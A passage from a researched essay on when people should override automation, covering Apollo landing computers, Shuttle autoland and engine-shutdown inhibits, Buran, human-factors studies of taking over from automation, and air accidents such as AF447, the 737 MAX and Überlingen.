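The computer restarted five times during the descent, but it still did nearly all the flying down to 650 feet and controlled the throttle from there to the surface. Without its help, Armstrong would have been flying in P67, the mode that had overloaded pilots in simulations.

Controllers in Houston assessed the alarms, which the crew could not have done alone, and tracked slow errors in navigation. They could do much less near the ground, because a signal took about one and a quarter seconds each way and NASA allowed 20 seconds for them to notice a problem and get the crew to abort. The landing radar measured height and speed, but no instrument on board could detect a boulder. Armstrong could look for boulders through the window. Aldrin read out a steady stream of numbers so that Armstrong could keep looking at the ground, and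 Armstrong depended on them more than he had expected.

The crew also lost the ability to abort before they landed. If the descent engine failed, they had to drop the lower half of the craft and climb away on another engine. Eppler quotes a rule that this could work only above a height of 80 feet plus ten times the descent rate in feet per second. When Aldrin called out 100 feet, they were descending at 3.5 feet per second, so the limit was 115 feet and they were already below it.

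Even at higher altitudes, the formal rules did not fully determine who decided. Poor communications were grounds for an abort, and Apollo 11's radio link kept dropping out. Eppler thinks that strict enforcement might have forced controllers to end the landing very early. Eugene Cernan, who commanded Apollo 17, said that he could probably have landed on the backup guidance system, though he remembered a rule against it. He asked who could know what a crew would have decided a few hundred feet up. Commanders wanted to land, and the people who might have restrained them were on Earth, a quarter of a million miles away. Armstrong admitted that he had been ready to abort in simulations but was "spring-loaded to the land position" on the real flight.

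Sharing the controls also caused a problem. The computer's motion sensors sat about four feet in front of the craft's centre of mass, so they moved up or down when the commander tilted the craft quickly. The computer registered this as a change in the rate of descent and adjusted the throttle. On the first two landings, thrust varied by about 25% from peak to trough.

A wrong figure for the engine's response time made the swings worse. The official document gave a lag of 0.3 seconds, but the engine had since been improved and the true lag was about 0.075 seconds. Eyles had compensated for only 0.2 seconds because that seemed enough in his simulations. His colleague Allan Klumpp later calculated that if Eyles had compensated for the full 0.3 seconds, the engine would have swung between minimum and maximum thrust. Eyles believes that Apollo 11 would then have had to abort, though he would like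 somebody with no stake in the matter to check. If he and Klumpp are right, the landing succeeded partly because Eyles didn't follow the specification.

### Six landings compared

Ragsdale says the pilots usually entered P66 at around 500 feet. Armstrong entered it slightly lower, and Pete Conrad of Apollo 12 entered it about ten seconds after passing 500 feet. Eppler found that on every flight the commander judged the computer's first landing point unsatisfactory.

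| Landing | The ground | Why the commander took over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11, July 1969, Armstrong | A plain, but with a boulder field in the way | To fly past the crater and its boulders | Safe, about four miles beyond the target |
| Apollo 12, November 1969, Conrad | Beside Surveyor 3, a robotic probe that had landed in 1967 | To get closer to the probe | Safe, an easy walk from it |
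| Apollo 14, February 1971, Shepard | Rougher terrain | To reach a better spot | Safe, after a repair to the abort software |
| Apollo 15, July 1971, Scott | Mountains | To finish at a spot he had shifted 18 times in P64, partly because the craft came in too far south | Safe |
| Apollo 16, April 1972, Young | Highlands, where the best photographs showed nothing smaller than about 20 metres | To reach a better spot | Safe, several orbits late because of an engine problem on the command ship |
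| Apollo 17, December 1972, Cernan | A mountain valley, the only site with good small-scale maps | To reach a better spot | Safe |

Apollo 12 shows how much of the crew's input could be fine adjustment. The computer's navigation was so accurate that Conrad shouted with surprise when he saw the right crater straight ahead. He shifted the landing target seven times, moving it a total of 417 feet farther along his flight path, by NASA's figures. After taking over in P66, he brought the craft 420 feet back, almost exactly undoing those shifts. Fjeld thinks that fuel sloshing in the tanks rocked the craft and spoiled Conrad's aim through the window marks, and that Conrad would have done better to leave the target alone until he took over.

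Dust hid the surface at the end of that flight, so NASA added an option to P66 that stopped sideways movement automatically while the commander controlled the descent. According to Fjeld, no commander used it. When Armstrong was asked about handing the craft back to the computer in mid-descent, he compared it to a car's cruise control. He said people use cruise control if they're used to it, and he had not practised handing control back.

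### Would an automatic landing have worked?

Apollo 11's navigation was off by about four miles, but that isn't a sufficient reason to think, as Ragsdale does, that it "probably would have crashed" in P65, the automatic landing program. The radar had corrected the computer's estimate of height, so P65 should have lowered the craft at three feet a second wherever it was, and it would have crashed only if the ground there was unsuitable for landing.

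NASA's analysis after the flight estimated that the computer would have landed the craft about 1,100 feet short of Armstrong's spot and 400 feet to one side. Ragsdale puts the actual landing 1,800 feet west of the crater, so the automatic one would have been roughly 700 feet west of it. This agrees with NASA's view that the craft was heading for the rocks just beyond the crater. Armstrong guessed that it was heading for the crater's outer north-east slope. Both places were dangerous, but a craft may still land on a clear patch among boulders, and nobody can say what each of its four feet would have hit.

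An automatic landing would also have kept the computer in P64, its most overloaded program, down to about 100 feet. The computer had kept working after every restart so far, but Klumpp later found that when an overload came and went, an old unfinished round of calculations could resume and send the autopilot the wrong steering commands. But the automatic landing would have been nearly a minute shorter, leaving much more fuel.

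A commander could reject a landing point without thinking it would kill him, so the six rejected points should not be counted as six automatic failures. Conrad wanted to be near a probe, and Armstrong joked to fellow test pilots about his "God-given right to be wishy-washy" over where he landed. The robotic Surveyor probes are a useful comparison because nobody steered them away from rocks. Five of the seven landed safely, and Eppler attributes the probable loss of the other two to propulsion trouble during their direct descent. But the probes were much smaller than the lunar module, and NASA could accept risks with a probe that it could not accept with a crew.

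So the six landings leave the failure rate of P65 unknown, but they give good reasons for having a commander who could override it. The most likely serious error was a bad landing point, which the computer had no way to detect and the commander could see through a window that did not depend on the computer. In the expected-value comparison, his chance of catching the error (d) was therefore high, but so was the burden of keeping him ready (c). Armstrong spent 285 hours in lunar module simulators before the flight, and three of NASA's five jet-powered landing trainers crashed, one of them with him at the controls. All the pilots ejected safely.

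### Apollo 14: the abort nobody ordered

On Apollo 14, a false signal came from the crew's own override, the abort switch on the lunar module's instrument panel. The computer kept checking whether anyone had pressed it. Before Alan Shepard and Edgar Mitchell began their descent in February 1971, the switch started to send the abort signal with nobody touching it. During the landing, the same signal could have made the computer fly them back up to orbit.

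The crew couldn't take over by hand because they needed the computer for the descent. Nobody could rewrite its programs either, because they were stored in copper wire woven through magnetic cores. But the computer also had a small rewritable memory for data. MIT News' *Landing Apollo via Cambridge* credits Eyles, who had written the code that monitored the switch, with devising a workaround. His procedure changed a few values in this memory so that the computer's records showed an abort already in progress, which made the monitoring code ignore the switch. Further changes then cleaned up the values so that the landing could go ahead normally.

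Houston read the procedure up by radio, and the astronauts entered it in 61 keystrokes without a mistake. They made the first change, which faked an abort, before the descent engine lit, and entered the rest while it was burning. The procedure presumably also stopped the computer from responding if the crew really pressed the switch, since the monitoring code could not distinguish a real signal from a false one. The crew would then have needed another way to abort, but that was a reasonable trade-off for preventing an abort that nobody had ordered.

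Eyles says that many versions of the incident circulate. In his, a programmer on Earth worked out which few numbers to change, two astronauts typed them in, and the computer flew the rest of the descent as usual until Shepard switched to P66. After the launch of Apollo 17, Eyles spent a few days at Cape Canaveral testing similar short programs that a crew could load if certain other things failed.

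## The Space Shuttle and Buran: automatic landing and automatic shutdown (1981–2011)

In 1970, Nevins expected crews to become supervisors as their equipment improved. He was right about most of each Space Shuttle mission from 1981 to 2011, because the shuttle's computers could fly the climb to orbit and nearly all of the return. But the commander landed by hand on every flight that reached a runway, although NASA had built a system meant to land the shuttle automatically.

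### Who flew the Shuttle

The Shuttle's orbiter, which carried the crew, launched under rocket power and glided back to land. On the way up, the computers steered and the crew monitored them. NASA's *Shuttle Crew Operations Manual* set out how crews should fly by hand during ascent, orbit and entry, and when they should take over.

The return was also automatic at first. In *Question RE landings* (2000), Mary Shafer, an engineer at NASA's Dryden flight research centre, explains that the pilot normally kept his hands off the controls until just before the wide final turn that lined the orbiter up with the runway. About four minutes passed from the start of that turn until the wheels stopped.

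Even then, the commander flew through the computers, because the orbiter was fly-by-wire. His stick sent them electrical signals, and they moved the control surfaces. Shafer points out that the stick and the surfaces had no other connection. The software also used speed and air pressure to set how strongly the surfaces should respond, and Hartman (2005) warns in *Approach, Landing and Rollout Flight Procedures Handbook* that bad air data could cause severe control problems.

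NASA's definition of manual control refers to bypassing the automation. The Shuttle's commander could bypass the guidance software, which determined the flight path, but not the flight-control software, which turned his commands into movement. Unlike Mercury, the Shuttle had no backup mechanical linkage.

### Four computers that agreed, and a fifth

Four of the orbiter's computers ran the same flight software and compared their results, so three could outvote one that broke down. Voting could not catch an error in the shared software, because all four would make the same mistake. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a set of NASA slides, this concern led NASA to include a fifth computer with independently written code for ascent and re-entry. NASA later required backup software of this kind, then relaxed the requirement.

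The fifth computer was a better spare than the standby inverter on Gordon Cooper's Mercury flight, which had met the same fault as the main one. But the crew had to select it, and an error shared by the other four computers would have been hard to recognise. Their outputs would still have matched, so the vote would have raised no alarm, and the crew would have had to notice that the orbiter was flying wrongly. Selecting the backup by mistake would also have replaced four working computers with one. No crew ever needed the backup in flight, so nobody knows how well people would have made that decision.

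### The automatic approach on STS-3

The automatic landing system took over at 10,000 feet and was designed to fly the orbiter to touchdown. *Space Shuttle autoland design* describes a 19-degree glide down to 2,000 feet, then a 1.5-degree glide, then a final flare to soften the landing. The designers made this path similar to the one a pilot would fly so that a pilot could take over more safely partway down.

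NASA tested the automatic landing system in stages. On the second flight, STS-2, it flew part of the approach. On the third, in March 1982, Jack Lousma was to let it fly down the steep glide and onto the shallow one, then land the orbiter himself. *Edited Oral History Transcript* (Lousma, 2010), an interview for NASA's oral history project, describes what happened.

He flew the orbiter by hand onto the steep glide, settled at exactly 285 knots, and switched on the automatic system at about 15,000 feet. The system followed the path well but could not hold the speed. It immediately closed the speedbrakes, panels on the tail that opened to increase drag, and the orbiter accelerated. As he was about to take manual control of them, the system opened them again, but too far, and the orbiter slowed below 285 knots. The software was set to close the brakes completely if the orbiter was below a certain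 speed at 4,000 feet. It did so, 1,500 feet higher than a pilot normally would have, and the orbiter came out of its pull-up much too fast.

Lousma said he took over at 150 to 200 feet. *Space Shuttle Automatic Landing Capabilities* (1992), an entry in NASA's database of lessons learned, gives the height as 125 feet. At about 270 knots on a 1.5-degree slope, the orbiter was descending roughly 12 feet a second, so he had about 10 to 17 seconds to get the feel of it and land. It was slightly to the right of the centre line, and he left it there because he was so close to the ground. He landed fast but within the orbiter's limits.

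The most alarming moment came after touchdown, when the nose began to drop too early. Lousma pulled back on the stick, with no apparent effect. He pulled again, and the nose rose rapidly before he brought it down. He later heard that an instability in the control software had caused this. This incident is poor evidence against automatic landing, because Lousma was flying by hand through faulty software.

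Lousma had flown about 800 practice approaches in NASA's training aircraft, but his training had not prepared him for the speedbrakes either. In the simulators, they moved in small steps, as a pilot would have moved them, and held the speed precisely, but the flight software behaved differently. Tests in a separate laboratory for the Shuttle's electronics might have revealed the problem, but each run there took 30 to 60 minutes to reach the last minute of speedbrake operation, so the crew mostly used the simulators. In the expected-value comparison, practice raises the chance of catching an error (d) only if the practice machine makes the same errors as the real one.

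### Two conclusions from the same landing

Lousma says NASA indefinitely stopped developing automatic landing after his flight. He says the official reason was that the Shuttle could not go around. If an airliner's automatic landing goes wrong, the pilot can apply power and climb away. The Shuttle was a glider and had "one and only one chance" to land, as flight director Hale (2009) writes in *Hochstein's Law*.

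He also argues that taking over late is itself dangerous. Someone who has been monitoring needs time to turn what they see into control movements, and that delay matters more the closer they are to the ground. He therefore thinks it safer for the commander to fly the whole approach. Later simulator experiments measured such delays in taking over.

NASA's 1992 lesson agrees about the takeover but draws the opposite conclusion. It recommends testing the automatic system through touchdown until the wheels stop. It describes the orbiter as on course and with the right energy when Lousma took over, which is hard to reconcile with his account of excessive speed. It also reports that he had difficulty getting "into the loop".

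Both have a point, because STS-3 tested a change of control a few seconds before touchdown, which may be worse than landing entirely by hand or entirely by computer. If a person can't take over usefully at that height, he is not much of a backup, and NASA should have compared the pilot alone with the computer alone. The lack of a go-around doesn't settle that comparison, since a pilot who misjudges a landing can't go around either, and the crew of STS-37 landed extremely short in 1991. NASA had no failure rate for the computer and could get one only by letting it land the shuttle.

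By 1992 NASA was planning longer flights, and its lesson gives this as a reason to test the automatic landing system and to ask whether the orbiter should be able to return with no help from the crew. Fatigue is an obvious part of that case, though the lesson does not mention it. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report* (1992) found that crews on extended flights were having trouble getting enough sleep. The panel, which advised NASA, also wanted a certified automatic landing system, but for different reasons, such as bad weather after the orbiter had left orbit or a damaged windshield, either of which could prevent even an alert commander from seeing the runway.

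NASA was preparing to test an automatic landing through touchdown when the panel wrote, but no Shuttle ever made one. The panel was also worried that NASA was responding to some requests for better software by adding crew procedures instead, even where software would have been safer. It asked for a review of which procedures people should perform.

### Buran lands itself

Soviet designers had made automatic control the normal mode since Vostok, and did so again with Buran, their shuttle. The Russian news agency TASS explains that the pilot was to keep his hands off the stick, and that touching it would switch off the automatic system. Touching the stick was a much simpler way to take over than the cancellation procedure that the Airbus pilot at Nagoya failed to carry out, but it also made an accidental takeover easier. Georgy Beregovoy had already snagged a Soyuz control stick with a camera.

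Buran made its only orbital flight on 15 November 1988, with nobody aboard (ESA, *1988 launch of Soviet Buran shuttle*, 2021). It circled the Earth twice and landed automatically.

*Trajectories of BURAN Orbiter's Descent and Landing* (Kirpischikov), written by one of the specialists involved, describes how the guidance worked. Buran entered the atmosphere at 100 kilometres altitude, about 8,000 kilometres from the runway, and had little more than half an hour to get there. The computer kept predicting how far the craft would glide, compared that with the distance left, and changed the bank angle to lose energy faster or slower, rather than following a fixed path. At 20 kilometres, it calculated four possible routes to the final approach and compared the energy each needed with the energy Buran had. The designers required Buran to land successfully even after any two failures in the landing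 systems.

Pre-flight calculations gave a 97% probability that Buran would take a southern route from its actual position at 20 kilometres, and a 3% probability that it would take a northern one. It took the northern one, which looked to people in mission control like a sudden sharp turn away from the runway. According to TASS, some suspected that the control system had failed and suggested blowing Buran up, and some had begun drafting an announcement of failure. Buran completed its loop and landed.

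Destroying Buran would have been a mistaken override that lost the vehicle. The controllers had reason to worry, since a craft that turned the wrong way might have come down somewhere dangerous. But the designers had foreseen the turn, and a person can't judge whether automation has failed without knowing what it does when it is working. TASS attributes the choice of route to a wind warning sent from the ground, which fits Kirpischikov's account, because wind changes how far a glider can go.

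The landing was very accurate, though the reported figures differ. A Soviet official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Shuttle Almost Right on Money* (1988) said Buran touched down 1.5 metres from the planned point and one second from the planned time. The reference site daviddarling.info reports a landing within three metres of the centre line in a crosswind of 34 miles an hour, which probably overstates the crosswind. Kirpischikov gives a gusty wind of 15 to 18 metres a second (34 to 40 miles an hour) blowing diagonally from ahead. If the angle was 45 degrees, the crosswind was 24 to 28 miles an hour, which is still a lot for a glider.

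TASS also claims that the Shuttle had no automatic landing capability, but NASA's documents contradict this. Both vehicles had the capability, but only the Soviet engineers used it. Buran's landing was automated, but it relied on navigation stations on the ground, so it was not autonomous in the spacecraft sense.

Buran's one orbital flight showed that a computer could land a heavy glider from orbit in strong wind, by a route its designers had thought unlikely. It can't show how often the computer would fail, because even a system that crashed on half its flights would have an even chance of succeeding on its first. Shuttle commanders landed safely all 133 times that they reached a runway. If their chance of crashing on each landing had been more than about 2.2%, a run that long would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The Soviet programme ended before Buran could build up a comparable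 record. The flight also didn't test whether the system could survive two failures, as required, or show what a cosmonaut in the cockpit would have done when the craft turned away from the runway.

### STS-51-F: a healthy engine stops

People were less inclined to dispute the automatic shutdown of the Shuttle's engines. Each of the three main engines had its own computer, which shut the engine down if a turbopump ran too hot, because an overheating pump could make the engine explode. Two sensors on each engine measured this temperature using very thin platinum wires, whose electrical resistance rose with the heat.

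On 29 July 1985, Challenger launched on mission STS-51-F. Its centre engine shut down less than six minutes later, although engineers concluded that the engine's pump had probably been working normally. The table follows *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in NASA Johnson Space Center's newspaper. Two of the times come from NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report*.

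| Time (min:s) | What happened | Automatic shutdown on the other two engines |
|---|---|---|
| 3:31 | One sensor on the centre engine failed, and the engine's computer disregarded it | On |
| 5:43 | The engine's other sensor drifted above the limit, and the computer stopped the engine | The system switched it off |
| About 7:00 | Challenger could now reach Europe on a single engine | The crew switched it back on |
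| 8:00 to 8:10 | Challenger passed the last point at which it could lose another engine and still drop its fuel tank safely | On |
| 8:13 | A sensor on a second engine failed, and the remaining one then approached the limit | The crew switched it off |
| 9:42 | The two engines shut down as planned | No longer needed |

The engine computers could recognise a broken sensor if its reading was absurd, but the second sensor on the centre engine failed with a reading high enough to indicate danger and low enough to be believable. Other data suggested that the pump was fine. The pressures were normal, and a valve that should have opened further if the pump was running hot had not moved. The engine's computer received the pressure readings, but its shutdown rule evidently did not require them to agree with the temperature. As with Gemini 6A's liftoff clock, the designers had let the system accept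 one faulty signal as proof.

With one engine shut down, Challenger could still reach a lower orbit. Flight controllers chose that option, and the commander, Gordon Fullerton, selected it with a dial and a button. Within 25 seconds of the shutdown, the orbiter was dumping propellant to reduce its weight. The team had practised a very similar failure three days earlier.

Two and a half minutes later, Jenny Howard, the controller responsible for the engines, faced a harder decision. Three of the six sensors had now failed, and one of the remaining three was behaving like the sensor that had stopped the centre engine. She called "limits to inhibit", an instruction to switch off the automatic shutdown. The flight director repeated it, the astronaut who spoke to the crew radioed it up, and the crew moved the switch. Howard made the call before the reading crossed the limit. Had she waited until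 then, the instruction would have had only a few seconds to pass through four people, because the engine's computer took one reading a second and could shut the engine down after three bad ones in a row.

### When to switch off a safety device

If the reading had been true, Howard's instruction would have been dangerous, because it removed the protection against an explosion. Let q be the probability that the high reading is true, E the loss if an overheating engine keeps running and explodes, and S the loss from shutting the engine down. If the reading crosses the limit, leaving the protection on costs S whether the reading is true or false, because the engine stops either way. Switching it off costs nothing if the reading is false and E if it is true. It is therefore worth switching off when

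**q·E < S**

If an explosion would be ten times as bad as losing the engine, the chance that the reading is true would need to be less than one in ten.

The evidence about the sensors kept q low, but S changed within a minute or so. At seven minutes, Challenger could land in Europe even if another engine stopped, so S was fairly small, and Howard had the protection switched back on. By 8 minutes 13 seconds, Challenger needed both remaining engines to reach orbit, so S was very large. The right setting depended on where the Shuttle was as well as the state of the engine. Howard said one of her team's most important jobs was working out "where that switch should be".

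The calculation slightly overstates the danger of switching the protection off, because people were still watching the engine and could have ordered a shutdown if other signs of overheating had appeared. That would have helped only if they could act before the engine exploded, and no such emergency occurred.

Howard's decision was sound on the evidence she had, but it may not have saved the flight. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, cautioned that nobody could know whether the last sensor would have stopped the engine. He thought one could fairly say only that her call could have saved the Shuttle. NASA had seen these sensors fail before and had a new type ready for the next mission.

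### The cable

In 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry after damage to its heat protection, and its crew of seven died. NASA then planned for any crew that found such damage in orbit to wait on the International Space Station for a second Shuttle to bring them home. Bergin (2006), in *RCO*, reports that earlier plans were to ditch the damaged Shuttle in the Pacific.

The Shuttle's computers could already guide it to a runway, but a crew member had to use cockpit switches to deploy the air data probes, lower the landing gear, and release the drag parachute. A 28-foot cable let the computers send these commands by connecting the cockpit controls to an electronics bay on the deck below (rufey, 2006, *Space Shuttle Gains Remote-Control Landing Capability*). Discovery first carried the cable on STS-121 in July 2006. According to *Shuttle to Carry Tools for Repair and Remote-Control Landing*,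 this was the first time in 25 years of Shuttle flights that controllers in Houston could have landed an orbiter remotely.

The Shuttle's designers wired the landing gear so that only the crew could lower it, whatever the software could do. The gear came down through doors in the heat shield and the crew could not raise it again in flight, so a false command during re-entry could have destroyed the orbiter. This precaution also meant that an empty Shuttle could have flown to the runway but could not have lowered its gear to land.

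Bergin suggests that the cable might also have helped if a crew became incapacitated during landing. Somebody would have needed to plug it in beforehand, but the plan was to connect it just before the crew abandoned the orbiter, which no crew ever had to do.

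## Aircraft and simulators: whether people can take over in time (1983–2026)

Jack Lousma's case against taking over a landing at the last moment was based on one Shuttle flight in March 1982. Six months later, at a conference in Baden-Baden, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge presented a general argument that supported a similar conclusion. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical plants and power stations, with some examples from aircraft. Researchers have been testing her argument ever since, and several air accidents have closely followed the pattern she described.

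### Why taking over gets harder

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, starts with the designer. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which normally includes monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation takes away what a person needs for both jobs:

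1. Manual skill fades without use, especially the sense of how strongly to act and when. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner.
2. Knowledge fades too. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. The first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.
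3. Awareness of what the process is doing takes time to build up. Operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Somebody who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.
4. Monitoring is a poor way to stay aware. Even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
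5. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual at the moment when they have less.

The operator also can't check the decisions of a computer that weighs more factors, and does so faster, than a person can. At best, they can judge whether those decisions look acceptable. Automatic control may hide a failure by compensating for it. An autopilot can hold the wings level against a growing imbalance until the controls reach their limit, and the pilot must then take over an aircraft that is about to roll over. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She also concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job.

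This doesn't mean that people should do everything by hand. Bainbridge thought it depended mostly on how much time a failure allowed.

| Situation | Her recommendation |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can be left for several minutes | A person works out what is wrong and acts |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | A person buys time with responses practised until they are automatic |
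| The response needs more actions than a person has time for | The machine takes some of them and a well-practised person takes the rest |
| The failure develops within seconds and without warning | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |

In the last case, she thought nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response was possible and a failure would be unacceptable.

Her paper is an argument and reports no new experiment. Some of the studies she cites also show that automation can help. In one, by Ephrath and Young, people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complicated cockpit simulator, presumably because the autopilot left them more attention for other tasks.

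### Slower recoveries in the laboratory

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how awareness affects people's ability to take over from automation. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system (a program that makes or recommends decisions), then made the program fail. People who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide what to do after the failure. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. The researchers thought people with more automation most likely lost awareness because they were passively receiving answers instead of working through the problem.

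People often describe this as being "out of the loop", which can mean lacking information or lacking control. Someone can have full authority over a machine without knowing what it is doing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, distinguish the two meanings and read Endsley and Kiris as writing mainly about information.

Other experiments gave different results, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but made performance worse when it failed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises this finding with the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the harder they fall". (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

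To get this result, they ranked the versions of each system by how automated they were and by how well people performed with them, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance improved with every increase in automation, and −1 that it worsened with every increase. The average was +0.51 for routine work, from 16 studies, and −0.34 for taking over by hand after a breakdown, from nine studies. The rankings depended on which differences were statistically significant, not on how large they were, so the averages show the direction of the effect but not whether a takeover took one second longer or thirty.

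The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among six studies that crossed this line, the correlation with recovery after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six had measured recovery, so designers should treat the result as suggestive. One exception was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which Endsley and Kaber had 30 people do a control task where the automation failed several times. The amount of automation made almost no difference to their recovery, and their awareness tended to improve with more automation.

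*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, one of the 18 experiments, tested people operating a simulated robotic arm in normal and abnormal conditions, with automation helping at different stages of the task. Of the 18, it showed the clearest gains in routine performance and the clearest loss of awareness. But the meta-analysis had no figure from it for how well people recovered by hand, which is what a spacecraft designer would most want to know.

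### Students and licensed operators

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a breakdown, and it found no effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the idea on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* reports that the crews became more aware as a computer carried out more of the procedures, and that they handled failures no worse.

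Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested the wrong kind of failure, because a valve in the plant stuck while the computer that ran the procedures kept working. This objection is strong, since the crews never had to take over from the automation. A pilot whose engine fails while the autopilot keeps flying is in a much better position than one whose autopilot has just switched itself off. The test of awareness was also unusual because it asked which readings mattered rather than what their current values were. The crews' own ratings did show more trouble with being out of the loop as automation increased. Both sides agree that too little research exists on professionals doing realistic work.

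Independent replication is rare too. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (2025) found that about 9% of the studies it coded in the field's main journal set out to replicate earlier work. In about three-quarters of those, at least one author had also worked on the original study.

A large experiment published in 2025 complicates the simple version of the lumberjack effect. In it, 192 people did a simulated air traffic control task in which one kind of automation highlighted aircraft on course to collide and another resolved the conflicts itself. Each kind of automation failed once. When people had both and only the resolving automation failed, they noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had the resolving automation alone, and missed it slightly less often. But when the highlighting failed too, they missed the failure more often, by 15 percentage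 points.

People who had only the highlighting, the lower degree of automation, did worst. When it failed to mark a conflict, they missed the conflict 42 percentage points more often than people with only the resolving automation missed that system's failure. Keeping a person in charge of decisions gives little protection if a machine has filtered what that person sees. The people with highlighting made every decision themselves, but they had come to rely on it to show them where to look.

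Professional experience doesn't remove this tendency either. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) describes two related problems. Complacency means monitoring automation too little, and it appears when several tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias leads people to miss problems the machine has not flagged and to follow its incorrect advice. Both affected experts and beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Automation bias also affected teams, so a second pilot is a weaker safeguard if both pilots trust the same display.

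Some of this complacency may be sensible. Watching a machine that is nearly always right takes attention away from other things, and people can't predict when it will be wrong.

### Air France 447: control returned without the information

How quickly a pilot has to take over depends on what the automation was doing. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (Boy, 2020) describes four layers of automation with different response times: about half a second for holding speed or heading, 15 seconds for guidance, a minute for navigation and ten minutes for managing air traffic. A pilot therefore has more time to think when taking over navigation than when taking over the stick, which means flying the aircraft at once.

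On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, and without reliable readings the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night. They had never trained to hand-fly at that altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

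The speed readings recovered within about a minute. By then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft had climbed and slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. The crew would probably have been safe if they had kept the nose angle and engine power roughly where they were.

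Their instruments made this hard to see. The stall warning sounded for almost a minute and then stopped, because the computers treated very low speed readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. The loss of reliable speed readings had also removed the automatic protection that normally stops an Airbus from stalling, so pulling back on the stick was far more dangerous than usual.

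The pilots had complete control of the aircraft throughout. They needed a clear account of what had failed, what still worked and what the autopilot had been doing just before it disconnected. This is an extreme case of the third step of Bainbridge's argument, because the crew had to act before they could form any picture of the situation.

### The 737 MAX: automation the pilots had not heard of

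Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor was faulty. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

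The crew of the Indonesian flight, Lion Air 610, brought the nose back up more than 20 times, but MCAS kept pushing it down. They could have stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail, but first they had to recognise what was happening while other false warnings were going off. American investigators found in 2019 that Boeing's tests of pilots' responses had not included those other warnings. In the expected-value comparison, this means Boeing had overestimated the pilots' chance of catching the error in time (d).

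By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told pilots about the problem, and the Ethiopian crew did use the switches. But they had to move the tail back with a hand wheel, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

*User Centered Design (VII)* (Xu, 2022) lists many causes of the crashes, from Boeing's management to certification and maintenance. On the pilots' side, Xu asks whether they could interrupt the automation quickly, whether the warnings made clear what was happening, and whether training had given them a correct picture of how the automation worked. The second crash shows that knowledge alone is not enough, because a switch that stops the automation is a poor override if the pilot then can't physically control the aircraft.

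### Überlingen: opposite orders

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on course to collide over southern Germany. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's onboard collision-avoidance systems issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their system's instruction, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's, so both aircraft descended. They collided, killing all 71 people on board.

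Boy points out that these systems had moved authority from the ground to the aircraft and from people to machines. He attributes the collision to incorrect use of the system, but that puts too much of the blame on the Tupolev's crew, because their rules were incomplete and partly contradictory about which order took priority. The machines had coordinated their two orders, whereas the controller did not know which order either crew had received from them. That is a good reason to give the machine priority in the last few seconds, and the international rules later clearly required pilots to follow it.

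Either order would have prevented the collision if both crews had obeyed the same source. NASA's mission rules for Gemini and Apollo had dealt with this kind of problem by specifying before the flight who could give which orders. The controller at Überlingen noticed the conflict too late to use the ten minutes that air traffic management normally allows.

### The F-16: a pilot who cannot take over

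Fighter pilots sometimes black out in hard turns. In 2016 this happened to a student flying an F-16 over Arizona, and his aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive.

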